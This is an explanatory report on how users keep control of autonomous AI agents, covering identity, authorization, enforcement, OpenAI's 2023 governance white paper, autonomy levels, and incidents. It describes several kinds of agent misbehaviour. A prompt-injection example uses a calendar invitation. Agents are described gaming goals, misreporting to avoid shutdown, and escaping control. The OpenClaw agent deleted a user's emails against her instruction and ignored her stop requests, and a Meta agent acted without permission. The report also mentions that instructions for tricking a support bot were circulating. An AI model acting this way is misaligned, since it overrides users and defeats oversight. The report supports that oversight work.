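# User control of autonomous AI agents: continuing authority, flexible policies and the limits of agent identity

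## User control, agent identity and the argument that links them

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, using software tools or other agents, to reach a goal its user sets. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does the planning. An agent with access to a user's mailbox can send an email as well as draft it, whereas a chatbot leaves the sending to a person. Agents also spend money, edit files and negotiate with each other, often while their users are not watching. User control is the user's ability to limit what an agent may do, change those limits later, and withdraw the agent's authority altogether. Some researchers argue that users need this control for as long as an agent exists, and that giving the agent an identity others can check does not provide it.

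According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agents differ from earlier language-model systems because they act autonomously, make long-term plans and accomplish "underspecified objectives". (Five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the guidance.) The last difference matters most because the agent makes the decisions that the user leaves open. If a user asks for a meeting some time next week, the agent chooses the hour, the guest list and the wording of the invitation without asking.

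An agent involves three parties: the developer, who makes the language model; the deployer, who builds the agent on top of it and runs it; and the user, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One company may fill two or all three of these roles. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) splits the deployer's role between agent developers, who build the systems for issuing credentials, and deployers, who configure them for a particular setting, but one term is enough for most purposes. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025), a design that lets users set who may contact their agents, defines the user as the agent's owner. But someone who subscribes to a calendar assistant owns neither the model nor the software, and can control the agent only through settings that the deployer chose to build.

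### A calendar agent from registration to deactivation

In an example from Syros and colleagues, Alice's calendar agent contacts Bob's calendar agent to arrange a meeting. Alice must first install her agent on her laptop and register it with a service that keeps a directory of agents. The agent then has an identifier that links it to her and to that device, but it cannot yet do anything.

Alice next grants the agent authority. She lets it read her calendar and send invitations, keeps it out of the rest of her mailbox, and allows her colleagues' agents to contact it, say, ten times each. Each of these rules is a policy, and the limit of ten is a budget. Users can easily grant too much at this point, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

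Syros and colleagues print the messages from one run of the task. Assuming Alice's agent opens the exchange, it asks Bob's agent for half an hour on a Tuesday. Bob's agent offers nine in the morning, which Alice's cannot do. Hers suggests noon, which Bob's cannot do, and they settle on two o'clock. Alice's agent then asks for Bob's email address, gets it and sends the invitation, although its opening message had asked Bob's agent to make the booking. Between colleagues, it doesn't matter which agent makes the booking or that Bob's agent gave out his address on request, but Alice and Bob probably would not have thought about either point while setting up the agents. If Alice had been watching and had seen her agent about to book over a medical appointment, she would have wanted to interrupt it, which means stopping it while it acts.

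A few weeks later, Alice starts work with an outside client and adds the client's agent to her permitted contacts. She also notices that a former colleague's agent keeps requesting meetings, and removes it from the list. Withdrawing a permission already granted is called revocation. It can be harder than editing a list, because the former colleague's agent may still hold an unexpired pass from last week.

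When Alice leaves the company, she deactivates the agent. Other agents should no longer be able to find it in the directory, and its access to her calendar should end at the same moment. Removing the agent from the directory is not enough if it still has a working key to her calendar.

### Identification, authentication, authorization, enforcement and attribution

People often run these five together under the word "identity". They come apart once a request from Alice's agent reaches Bob's.

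Identification is a claim about which agent is making a request, such as "this is Alice's calendar agent". Authentication is the check on that claim. The same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions, so its behaviour cannot serve as a signal of identity, as *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, concludes. The check therefore has to rely on something the agent holds, usually a key for making digital signatures.

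A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically related numbers. Alice's agent keeps the private key and signs its request with it. Bob's agent checks the signature with the public key, which anyone may have. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a valid signature shows where the message came from and that nobody altered it on the way, and it stops the signer from later denying having signed it. A signature does not keep the message secret or show that the private key is still in the right hands, so a signature made with a stolen key also passes the check.

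Signature schemes also use hash functions, which turn data of any length into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). NIST requires the hash functions it approves to make it infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or two different inputs that produce the same output. Alice can therefore sign the hash of a document instead of the document itself. If someone changes the ten in her contact rule to a hundred, the rule's hash no longer matches the one she signed.

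Once Bob's agent has verified the signature, it has identified the agent making the request, but it must still decide whether to authorize that agent to take half an hour of Bob's Tuesday. NIST's *authorization* entry lists over a dozen definitions. Apart from those about officials approving whole systems, they describe either privileges granted in advance or the decision to permit or deny a particular request. The difference matters when, for example, Alice has given her agent standing permission to send invitations but her policy forbids sending one to a stranger at midnight. Fernández-Fernández (2026) writes in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that authorization may require authentication or delegation, but that neither establishes that a particular request is authorized.

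A refusal has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. The engineers' association IEEE describes the standard arrangement, in which a "decision point" compares the request with the policy and returns permit or deny, while a separate "enforcement point" intercepts the request. With agents, it matters a good deal where these two points are located. If Alice's only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it never to share her diary, both points are inside the language model whose conduct is in doubt. Effective enforcement blocks the forbidden action whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

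Attribution links an action or message, after the fact, to the agent that produced it and to that agent's user. Signatures provide the technical basis because they let a third party verify that data originated with the holder of a particular private key, a property NIST includes in its definition of non-repudiation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution more broadly, as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome. This is harder to establish, because a log may show that Alice's agent sent the invitation without showing whose text led it to do so.

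Authentication also does not guarantee attribution. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that a system may authenticate a key or an account without establishing whether the intended agent is using it, or for whom. This happens most simply when Alice gives the agent her own password, since everything it does then appears to be done by her. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes this as a common habit and recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

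### The argument in five premises

With those terms in hand, the case for continuing user control runs as follows.

1. Agents can depart from their users' wishes, through error, through manipulation by others, or through aims of their own.
2. Nobody can foresee every departure when granting authority, and circumstances change afterwards.
3. So users need to be able to limit, change and end an agent's authority throughout its lifecycle.
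4. A verifiable identity lets others establish who an agent is. It does not limit what the agent does.
5. So an agent's identity needs a binding to its user, and it needs to come with enforceable policies that the user can change.

Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues (2026) make this argument in a few lines in *MAGIQ*, which presents a system of signed budgets for agents' interactions. They say that agents may go rogue and that several works therefore argue for continuous user control, and they conclude that verifiable identities "alone are not sufficient". Syros and colleagues trace the demand for continuous control to OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents. The numbered version of the argument adds steps that *MAGIQ* leaves unstated. The most important is the step about foresight, because without it the argument would leave open the possibility that a user could write good rules on the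 first day and never change them.

The claim that agents can depart from their users' wishes is empirical but modest, since it requires only that such departures be possible. How often they happen affects how much control is worthwhile. An agent can depart from its user's wishes through error, as when Alice asks for a meeting after the deadline and the agent has the wrong deadline. It can also be manipulated, mostly through prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads causes it to follow someone else's instructions. For example, an outsider might send Alice an invitation with a description written like a note to her assistant, asking it to forward next month's diary to another address. The language model receives Alice's instructions and the invitation as one run of text, with no reliable mark on the parts that carry authority. If the agent complies, it sends the diary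 under its own valid signature.

The phrase "aims of their own" covers agents that meet the letter of a goal at the expense of its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a reboot. The phrase also covers the more alarming case of an agent that tries to avoid a shutdown by misreporting what it has done, and the argument works with either case.

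How far anyone can foresee an agent's actions is also an empirical question. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open problem in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper that lists calendar management among its possible use cases. Security practice calls for "least privilege", the minimum access that a job requires, and they ask how anyone can establish that minimum when the actions an agent will need to take are not fully predictable at the outset. Changing circumstances are a separate reason for control, and would apply even to an agent that never erred. Alice may change jobs, fall out with the client or change her mind, and a system that checks permissions only at start-up would keep acting on permission she would no longer give.

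All this shows that someone should be able to restrain the agent, but not that it should be the user. The deployer, the developer or Alice's employer could do it, and any of them may understand the system better than she does. The argument for user control also needs a value judgement, that whoever bears the consequences should decide. One could reject that judgement without disputing any facts about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate, for instance, wants system designers or operators to decide when an action requires human approval, and is mainly concerned that the agent should not decide this for itself. The distinction between operator and user matters for Alice, who subscribes to an agent run by someone else, but not for an organisation that runs its own agents, because it is both.

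The principle also applies to people other than Alice. Bob bears consequences if Alice's agent floods his with requests, and so does her employer if the diary leaks. Applied consistently, the principle gives each user a say over their own agent and over who may approach it, and it probably gives the employer a say as well. Someone could accept the principle and still doubt that ordinary users will write sensible rules, but that doubt can be tested empirically. Alice can have control "throughout" without approving every action. The NIST post warns that agents which ask too often condition people to click "allow" by reflex. Rules that she sets in advance and can revise would spare her most of those requests for approval.

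The claim that an identity does not limit an agent's conduct is close to a point about definitions, and some of the apparent disagreement over it is about wording. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an identity credential as establishing who is acting and with what delegated authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for credentials with a defined scope and a time limit. In this sense an identity does seem to contain limits, but only because the credential also records what the agent is authorized to do. A credential that reads "may send invitations" does not prevent other actions unless some system refuses requests for them. A better defence of identity is that limits have to apply to an identifiable agent. Alice cannot revoke an agent's permissions if nobody can tell it apart from other agents. Users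 may also be more careful if others can trace an agent back to them. The argument is compatible with both points, since it denies only that identity is enough to limit conduct.

The conclusion's additions to agent identity are mostly practical. Binding an agent to a user determines whose policy applies and who may change it. Enforcement has to work from outside the model, because an agent that ignores its user's wishes can also ignore a written rule. The conclusion still depends on the value judgement about who should decide, and the requirements it sets out for control may not be sufficient.

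The premise that nobody can foresee every departure also counts against policies, because it means that nobody can write a rule against each one. The natural remedy is to write rules as permissions (these contacts, this many messages), which block whatever they don't allow, and to revise them as problems appear. This helps, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions. An agent allowed ten contacts can still arrange ten pointless meetings, and if Bob's agent is on the approved list, Alice's agent can send it her whole diary without exceeding any limit.

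## OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents

The designers of SAGA (Syros and colleagues) and MAGIQ (Avizheh and colleagues) both draw the demand for continuing user control from a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) was largely about future agents, because systems like GPT-4 could then complete only a narrow range of real-world tasks. It proposed seven practices and listed open questions about each. With the paper's release, OpenAI also offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on agents' effects and on making them safe.

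The white paper is mainly concerned with ensuring that at least one person or legal entity is accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. This requires people to agree in advance on what a prudent developer, deployer and user would each do, so that they can tell who fell short after an accident. The paper makes no strong recommendation about how to divide the blame.

### The cheesecake and the plane ticket

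The white paper gives the example of a user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues list four parties that could have prevented the purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following its user's goals. The deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have refused to let a system with a reputation for mistakes buy anything. The airline could have required a human to consent to the purchase. Because each could have acted, each can blame the others, and a party may end up responsible for something it had no reasonable way to prevent.

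Of the four remedies, user approval looks like the best here, since anyone would notice a flight to Tokyo among their groceries. Shavit and colleagues concede that a developer cannot guarantee a model's behaviour in advance, and a user who never delegates purchases cannot have the agent do the shopping. A spending limit of fifty dollars would also have worked, although they do not suggest it. A verifiable identity would not have helped much, because the airline would still have sold the ticket once it knew whose agent was buying it.

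### Limits, approvals and records

The first practice is for the deployer or user to check that an agent suits the task. This is hard because small error rates compound. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. One early deployer, building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud services, tested its information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately, but success on each does not show that the agent can combine them. Shavit and colleagues conclude that while testing remains immature, deployers and users may have to rely on the other practices.

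The most familiar of these is per-action approval for decisions where even a small chance of error is unacceptable, such as a large and irreversible payment. Shavit and colleagues warn that a user who has to approve many actions must approve each one quickly, and may not know enough about any of them to judge it. They leave open whether minimum review times would keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp".

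Deployers can also make an agent "time out" periodically until a human reviews and reauthorizes it. The stated purpose is only to catch agents that run unsupervised for longer than anyone intended. But this is the closest the paper comes to continuing authority, because the agent's authority lapses unless the user renews it, whereas revocation depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. If Alice's calendar agent stopped every Friday until she had looked over its contacts, the former colleague would probably not have stayed on the list for weeks. However, the agent would also stop while she was on holiday, and she might get into the habit of renewing it without looking.

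Shavit and colleagues say some actions, such as controlling weapons, should be off limits entirely. The developer, the deployer or the user could set such limits. They warn that hard-coded limits may become less effective as agents improve, because an agent can get someone else to take a forbidden action. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email could persuade a person to take the action for it. This is a problem for any enforcement scheme, including one outside the model, because every action the agent itself took was permitted. Shavit and colleagues suggest confining agents to monitored channels and running them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), though they doubt that current sandboxes would contain a highly capable agent.

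Developers can also give a model sensible defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money, and train it to ask when a goal is unclear. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's later rules for its models, takes the same approach. One of its examples is an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Defaults like these would have saved the cheesecake user a good deal of money, but they can't enforce anything because they depend on the model to follow them.

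For actions that don't merit an approval, Shavit and colleagues want deployers to give the user a ledger of what the agent has done. A ledger can cover far more actions than approval can, and it barely slows the agent down. Shavit and colleagues add that actions the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. Otherwise, the user might learn of damage only when it is too late to undo. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, makes the same distinction, calling it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible.

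The ledger is also useful only if people can find the mistake in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies of how people check an agent's work, and found that participants missed small but consequential errors in a long display of steps and summaries. Shavit and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They suggest also showing users the agent's written reasoning, but warn that it may become too long to follow and that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down.

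If users cannot keep up with an agent, they or the deployer could run a second AI system to check its reasoning and actions. This might double the computing cost, and a prompt injection that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. Monitoring also threatens privacy and can leave users more exposed to the deployer. A deployer that keeps records of sensitive sessions puts the people in them at risk, users who feel watched may censor themselves, and an authoritarian government could use the same monitoring systems for central control.

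### Attributability and interruptibility

Section 4.6 covers attributability, which is meant for cases where nobody can prevent the harm at the level of the user or deployer. For example, a criminal who runs an agent to scam people will not restrain it, but might be deterred if others could trace it. Shavit and colleagues therefore raise the idea of giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user behind it. The identifier might also name the underlying model, any certifications and the data centre.

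The white paper would keep this identification optional in many circumstances, because a universal scheme could become a tool of surveillance. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving private data or money, the other party could refuse to proceed without it. Criminals would have a strong incentive to forge identifiers, as they do with identity checks in banking. The scheme also doesn't help victims who never deal with the agent, such as the targets of a hacker whose agent helped write the attack. Later identity schemes are much more detailed. The white paper's identifier protects other people from the user, and nothing in the section suggests that it gives users any control over their own agents.

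Section 4.7 of the white paper covers interruptibility and maintaining control. Shavit and colleagues call the ability to turn an agent off crude but "a critical backstop". They suggest that deployers could have to ensure that a user can always start a graceful shutdown, either of one category of actions (for instance, by revoking the agent's access to financial credentials) or of the whole agent.

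Shutdown needs to be graceful because it can interrupt an agent partway through a task. Suppose an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when its user shuts it down. Two people now expect a meeting that may never happen. The white paper proposes that the agent prepare a fallback before it begins, such as a script that tells those two that the agent has stopped. Fallbacks are harder to write for longer tasks, and carrying one out may take another agent, which would presumably need an off-switch too.

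The agent must also be unable to block or tamper with the shutdown. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers or deployers make stopping on request the agent's top priority, except possibly when it is helping in a life-threatening emergency. The same should hold for any agents it has started. This is weaker than revoking credentials because it relies on a goal inside the model.

Some users will be unable or unwilling to stop an agent that is doing harm, so the deployer and the operator of the data centre should be able to stop it too, and may share responsibility if they fail to. To do this, they need to know roughly what they are running, which again reduces privacy. Shavit and colleagues also consider automatic shutdowns modelled on the circuit breakers that halt stock market trading. In the worst case, nobody can stop the agent, because too much depends on it or because it has copied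 itself out of reach. For this case, Shavit and colleagues mainly propose deciding beforehand who will be liable even after losing control, in the hope that this encourages stronger controls.

### Who has to act

The table shows who would carry out each practice. All of it is tentative, and the paper's usual verbs are "could" and "may".

| Practice | Who acts | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Checking suitability | Deployer or user; developer for some tests | May do the checking |
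| Limits and approval | Deployer, developer or user | Approves high-stakes actions, may set limits |
| Default behaviour | Developer and deployer | Can usually overrule the defaults |
| Legible activity | Mainly the deployer | Receives the ledger |
| Automatic monitoring | Deployer or user | May run a monitor |
| Attributability | Nobody in particular; third parties may demand identification | Becomes traceable |
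| Interruptibility | Deployer, developer and data centre operator | Can trigger a shutdown |

The paper is at least as much about what deployers owe users as about what users control. Deployers have duties in six of the seven practices, and no practice is the responsibility of users alone. In three of those six (default behaviour, legible activity and interruptibility), users have no duties, only a power or benefit that someone else must provide.

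The dependence is plainer in OpenAI's later *Model Spec*, which ranks instructions from the businesses that build on OpenAI's models above instructions from those businesses' users. (The *Model Spec* calls these businesses developers; this report calls them deployers.) OpenAI trusts that businesses which restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may be true of calendar apps, where switching is easy, but it's less reassuring for someone whose employer chose the agent.

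### How later papers cite it

Syros and colleagues describe the white paper in two quite different ways. They present it in their introduction and background sections as advocating user control and oversight throughout an agent's operation and lifecycle, partly to guard against malicious agents. They say only, in their survey of related work, that it highlights unique identification and interruptibility, notes the problem of forged identities and stresses graceful shutdown.

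Avizheh and colleagues repeat the broad version a year later in MAGIQ, writing that "several works" argue for continuous user control, but they cite only Shavit and colleagues for the claim. The plural may be a slip, but the apparent consensus is one white paper as read by two overlapping teams. Two of the five MAGIQ researchers, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru, also worked on SAGA.

The narrow description is more accurate. The broad one has some basis, since approvals, time-outs, ledgers and shutdown together cover much of an agent's operation, and the user is supposed to be able to shut it down at any time. But when Shavit and colleagues write of the "life-cycle of creating and using agents", they include the developer's work on the model, and they are asking which party should act at which stage. They also explicitly say that none of their practices covers the security measures needed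 to keep attackers from hijacking agents, so the paper is an odd source to cite on malicious agents.

The paper has little on flexible policies either. It mentions that users might set limits and discusses how they could revoke access, but it hardly covers users who keep adjusting an agent's permissions. Avizheh and colleagues add that idea themselves, along with the inference that identities are not enough. The inference is compatible with the white paper, which treats attributability and interruptibility as separate practices with separate purposes, but it needs its own justification.

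### Two later positions on autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the white paper and would rule out fully autonomous agents altogether. Its four authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They rank systems by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths in the program, picks tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

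They reviewed products, industry surveys and research, and judged how benefits and risks change along this scale for fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that risks increase as users give up more control, and that full autonomy brings no clear benefit to offset them. These are reasoned judgements, not based on incident rates. Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people exposed the error by comparing warning systems. The example is a good argument for keeping a person who can refuse an action, but it is less relevant to whether an agent should be allowed to write code.

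Mitchell and colleagues' argument depends on how they define a fully autonomous agent, and their paper gives two versions. In the text, it is an agent that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels drops that condition, so the calendar agents that Syros and colleagues tested would qualify under its wording, because they write and run Python code as they work. The version with the condition is easier to defend, and it makes the constraints central. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents, but call for reliable override systems and ways to verify that an agent cannot override limits set by people. This is close to the case for enforceable policies, although they do not say that the user should set them.

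Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, reject the assumption that more capable agents must be more autonomous. They treat autonomy as a design decision and define five levels by the user's role. Their example is a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

- As an operator, the user plans the research and the agent helps when asked.
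- As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and can pause the agent, which leads the work.
- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels. The scale measures how involved the user is, not how much authority the user has. Alice could ignore her agent for a month and still cut its contact list whenever she liked. An observer can use the off-switch to end the agent's authority but cannot limit or change it, so an agent at this level does not meet two of the three demands in the argument for user control.

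Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The company that builds the agent would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and an outside body would test it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the version later published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, suggests the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a non-profit evaluator, as issuers. The tester could let the agent attempt tasks alone, then with increasing help until it reaches a pass mark, and set its level according to the help it needed. New tools or a new environment would require a renewal.

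A certificate would let other companies and other agents know what to expect from an agent, and would hold its builder to a maximum level of autonomy. It would give the user no new control, since the builder chooses the level. Feng and colleagues also count an AI system as a "user" if it issued the request, so an agent certified to seek approval could apparently get it from another agent, without a person deciding anything.

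### What oversight costs

Close oversight can remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that compiles radiology reports and asks patients routine follow-up questions, which gives the radiologist time to see many more patients. A radiologist who has to approve every question loses most of that time. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, would let routine work run without review as long as it stays within declared limits. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a user who does not understand very complex material may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

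Competition adds to the pressure. Shavit and colleagues describe a software firm that suspects a rival of letting agents write code unsupervised and feels it must do the same, even if both firms would prefer to go slower. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, gave a similar reason for using the tools: "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind".

One reply is that unsupervised agents waste time too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that tracing an error back through a chain of steps can be slow and stressful. Software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that agents they left entirely alone often filled gaps in the instructions wrongly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the people who build agents mostly judge them by speed, accuracy and throughput and treat oversight as a separate matter,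 so an approval that prevents a disaster can look like a delay.

The objection applies mostly to per-action approval. A spending limit takes a minute to set and needs no more attention until the agent reaches it, and an off-switch needs almost none until the user has to use it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the user's attention as limited and reserves it for the few requests that deserve it. Some users already seem to be moving this way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises usage data from the AI company Anthropic. Experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often.

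Someone still has to decide which actions need attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that commercial platforms have converged on pausing before "consequential" actions, but Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably identify them. A fixed rule doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. For example, "Ask me before spending more than fifty dollars" would have let the agent buy the eggs and cream cheese but made it ask before booking the flight.

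## Incidents in which agents acted outside their users' instructions

The argument for user control assumes that agents can depart from their users' wishes. In the best-known example so far, an agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue described the incident in posts on X on 23 February 2026. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and can execute commands on the machine. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini, which made her the deployer as well as the user, so she could change every setting.

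### The inbox deletion

Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail in other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to".

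The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts with a description of her screenshots. They show the agent searching the inbox twenty messages at a time, then moving to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep, a step that a comment in its command called the "nuclear option". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed all the processes on it.

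Goldman says that Yue lost her entire inbox, but most other accounts say she lost hundreds of messages, which fits better with the cut-off date and the keep list. Incident databases date the deletion to 23 February, the day of the posts. But Goldman's article was already online by mid-afternoon that day in New York, so an exchange at six in the evening probably took place on the Sunday or earlier.

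Yue attributed this to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to OpenClaw's documentation at the time (OpenClaw, 2026), when a session nears that limit, the program summarises the older part of the conversation and keeps recent messages intact. The model then works from the summary in place of the older messages. Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her original instruction. If the summary included the task of clearing out old mail but left out the condition, nothing in the model's remaining text showed that it was supposed to wait.

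This is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were recent. Another user on X suspected the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find beforehand but might have missed something, and that she had not figured that part out. AI Chief's *Meta AI researcher's inbox overrun by rogue agent* notes that the news site TechCrunch could not independently verify her account.

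### An instruction is not an enforced limit

With per-action approval, a program outside the model holds each command until the user responds. Yue's instruction resembled this, but nothing outside the model enforced it, so it worked only as long as the model retained the instruction and paused for her answer.

OpenClaw gives the model a standing text at the start of every run. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a page about that text, describes the safety guardrails in it as advisory and says they "do not enforce policy". To enforce policy, the page recommends tool restrictions, command approvals, sandboxing and lists of permitted senders. OpenClaw (2026) had published this warning by 31 January, about three weeks before the deletion. Yue's instruction was even weaker than those guardrails because it was an ordinary chat message, which could be lost when compaction summarised the conversation.

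An instruction and an enforced limit are hard to tell apart while the agent follows the instruction. In the test inbox, the agent waited for approval every time, as it would have if a mechanism had forced it to. Yue could learn from weeks of good results that the model followed her instruction in a small inbox, but not what would happen if it didn't.

A stricter policy would have prevented the deletion. The task was to suggest what to delete, which requires permission to read mail but not to move or trash it. With read-only access, the agent could have done no worse than send her a bad list, even if it lost the instruction. She could have granted it permission to delete after reading the list.

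An approval step would probably have worked too, but Yue might also have had to approve harmless searches, and after weeks of good results she might have approved the deletion without reading it closely. In its later security documentation, OpenClaw says that commands on the user's machine run without approval prompts by default, and that this is a deliberate choice. Users can turn approvals on. The tool that the agent uses to edit its own configuration blocks changes to the approval setting, so the user doesn't have to trust the model to leave it alone.

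A verifiable identity would have made no difference, because the agent connecting to the mail service was Yue's own and was using access she had given it.

When Yue confronted the agent afterwards, it replied that it had violated her instruction and had saved a "hard rule" to its memory: show the plan, get approval, then execute. OpenClaw includes the main memory file in the model's input on ordinary turns, so the rule would probably survive compaction better than a chat message did. But the rule is still an instruction that the model could fail to follow, and OpenClaw shortens the file if it grows too long.

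### A request to stop is not a stop mechanism

OpenClaw could already stop a run without the model's cooperation, by checking incoming messages for a stop command and ending the run itself. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from around the time of the incident, shows that the earlier version recognised single words such as "stop", "abort" and "exit". The word had to be the whole message. According to AI Chief, other users on X later suggested the exact syntax for stopping the agent.

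None of her messages matched a stop command in OpenClaw. The message "stop" would have ended the run, but OpenClaw treated "Stop don't do anything" as ordinary text for the model, although a person would read both as the same request. It is unclear whether her messages reached the model too late or reached it and had no effect.

OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list in the version numbered 24 February. The release notes do not mention Yue, but the timing and the choice of phrases make a coincidence unlikely. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now includes all three of her orders, but not "stop deleting my emails". By default, a message like that goes to the model at its next step and can only influence what the model does. According to the same page, users who want to end a background command should ask the agent to kill it, so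 stopping the command again depends on the agent.

Killing the processes worked regardless of what the agent was doing, but Yue had to be at the machine to do it. It also was not the graceful shutdown that OpenAI, in its white paper, wanted users to be able to start at any time. A stop that worked from her phone would have prevented the deletions after 6:01. It would not have saved the messages already in the trash, and it would not have helped if she had been asleep. A stop limits the damage only after the user notices the action, while a policy can block the action beforehand.

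### Disclosures that nobody can take back

Agents can complete some harmful actions before anyone can intervene. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Katie Paul of Reuters describes it as modelled on OpenClaw and says users choose which of their apps it can reach. The Guardian reportedly covered a case that month in which Muse gave out a user's home address without permission.

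A working stop control would have helped only if the user had known the agent was about to send the message, and revoking the agent's access afterwards could not undo the disclosure. Proof of the agent's identity would have shown the recipient whose agent had sent the address, but it would not have prevented the disclosure. Checking the recipient's identity might have helped, but only if the agent had mistaken one person for another.

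Whether a stricter policy would have prevented the disclosure depends on what the existing one allowed. According to SiliconANGLE, a component called Sentinel monitors everything that leaves the isolated environment in which Muse runs and checks for a policy that authorizes it. If a broad permission covered the address, a narrower one could have blocked the disclosure. For example, a user might let the agent give the address to a shop delivering a parcel, but not to someone selling a bicycle online. If no permission covered the address, enforcement failed and a stricter policy would not have helped.

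An approval step would be a good safeguard here, because a person needs only a second or two to judge a prompt that names the recipient and the address. It would work only if Muse treated the address as sensitive. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent asks for approval of more sensitive actions and lets previously authorized, lower-risk tasks proceed. Sharing a home address could fit either category, since the agent needs the address for every delivery, but it can put someone in danger if the wrong person gets it.

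An agent's advice can also lead to a disclosure. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in which an engineer posted a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague asked an agent to analyse it. The agent responded without permission, and its advice was flawed. When an employee acted on it, engineers without authorization could see large amounts of sensitive data for over two hours. Meta confirmed that an incident occurred. An approval step would have let the colleague read the answer first, although they might well have missed the mistake. Limiting the agent's own access to the data would not have prevented the exposure, because a person made the change that caused it, but limiting what the employee could change might have.

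### The Instagram support bot

On the last weekend of May 2026, hackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting account passwords had begun to circulate on Telegram. The assistant would add a new email address to an existing account during a password reset without verifying that the person asking owned the account.

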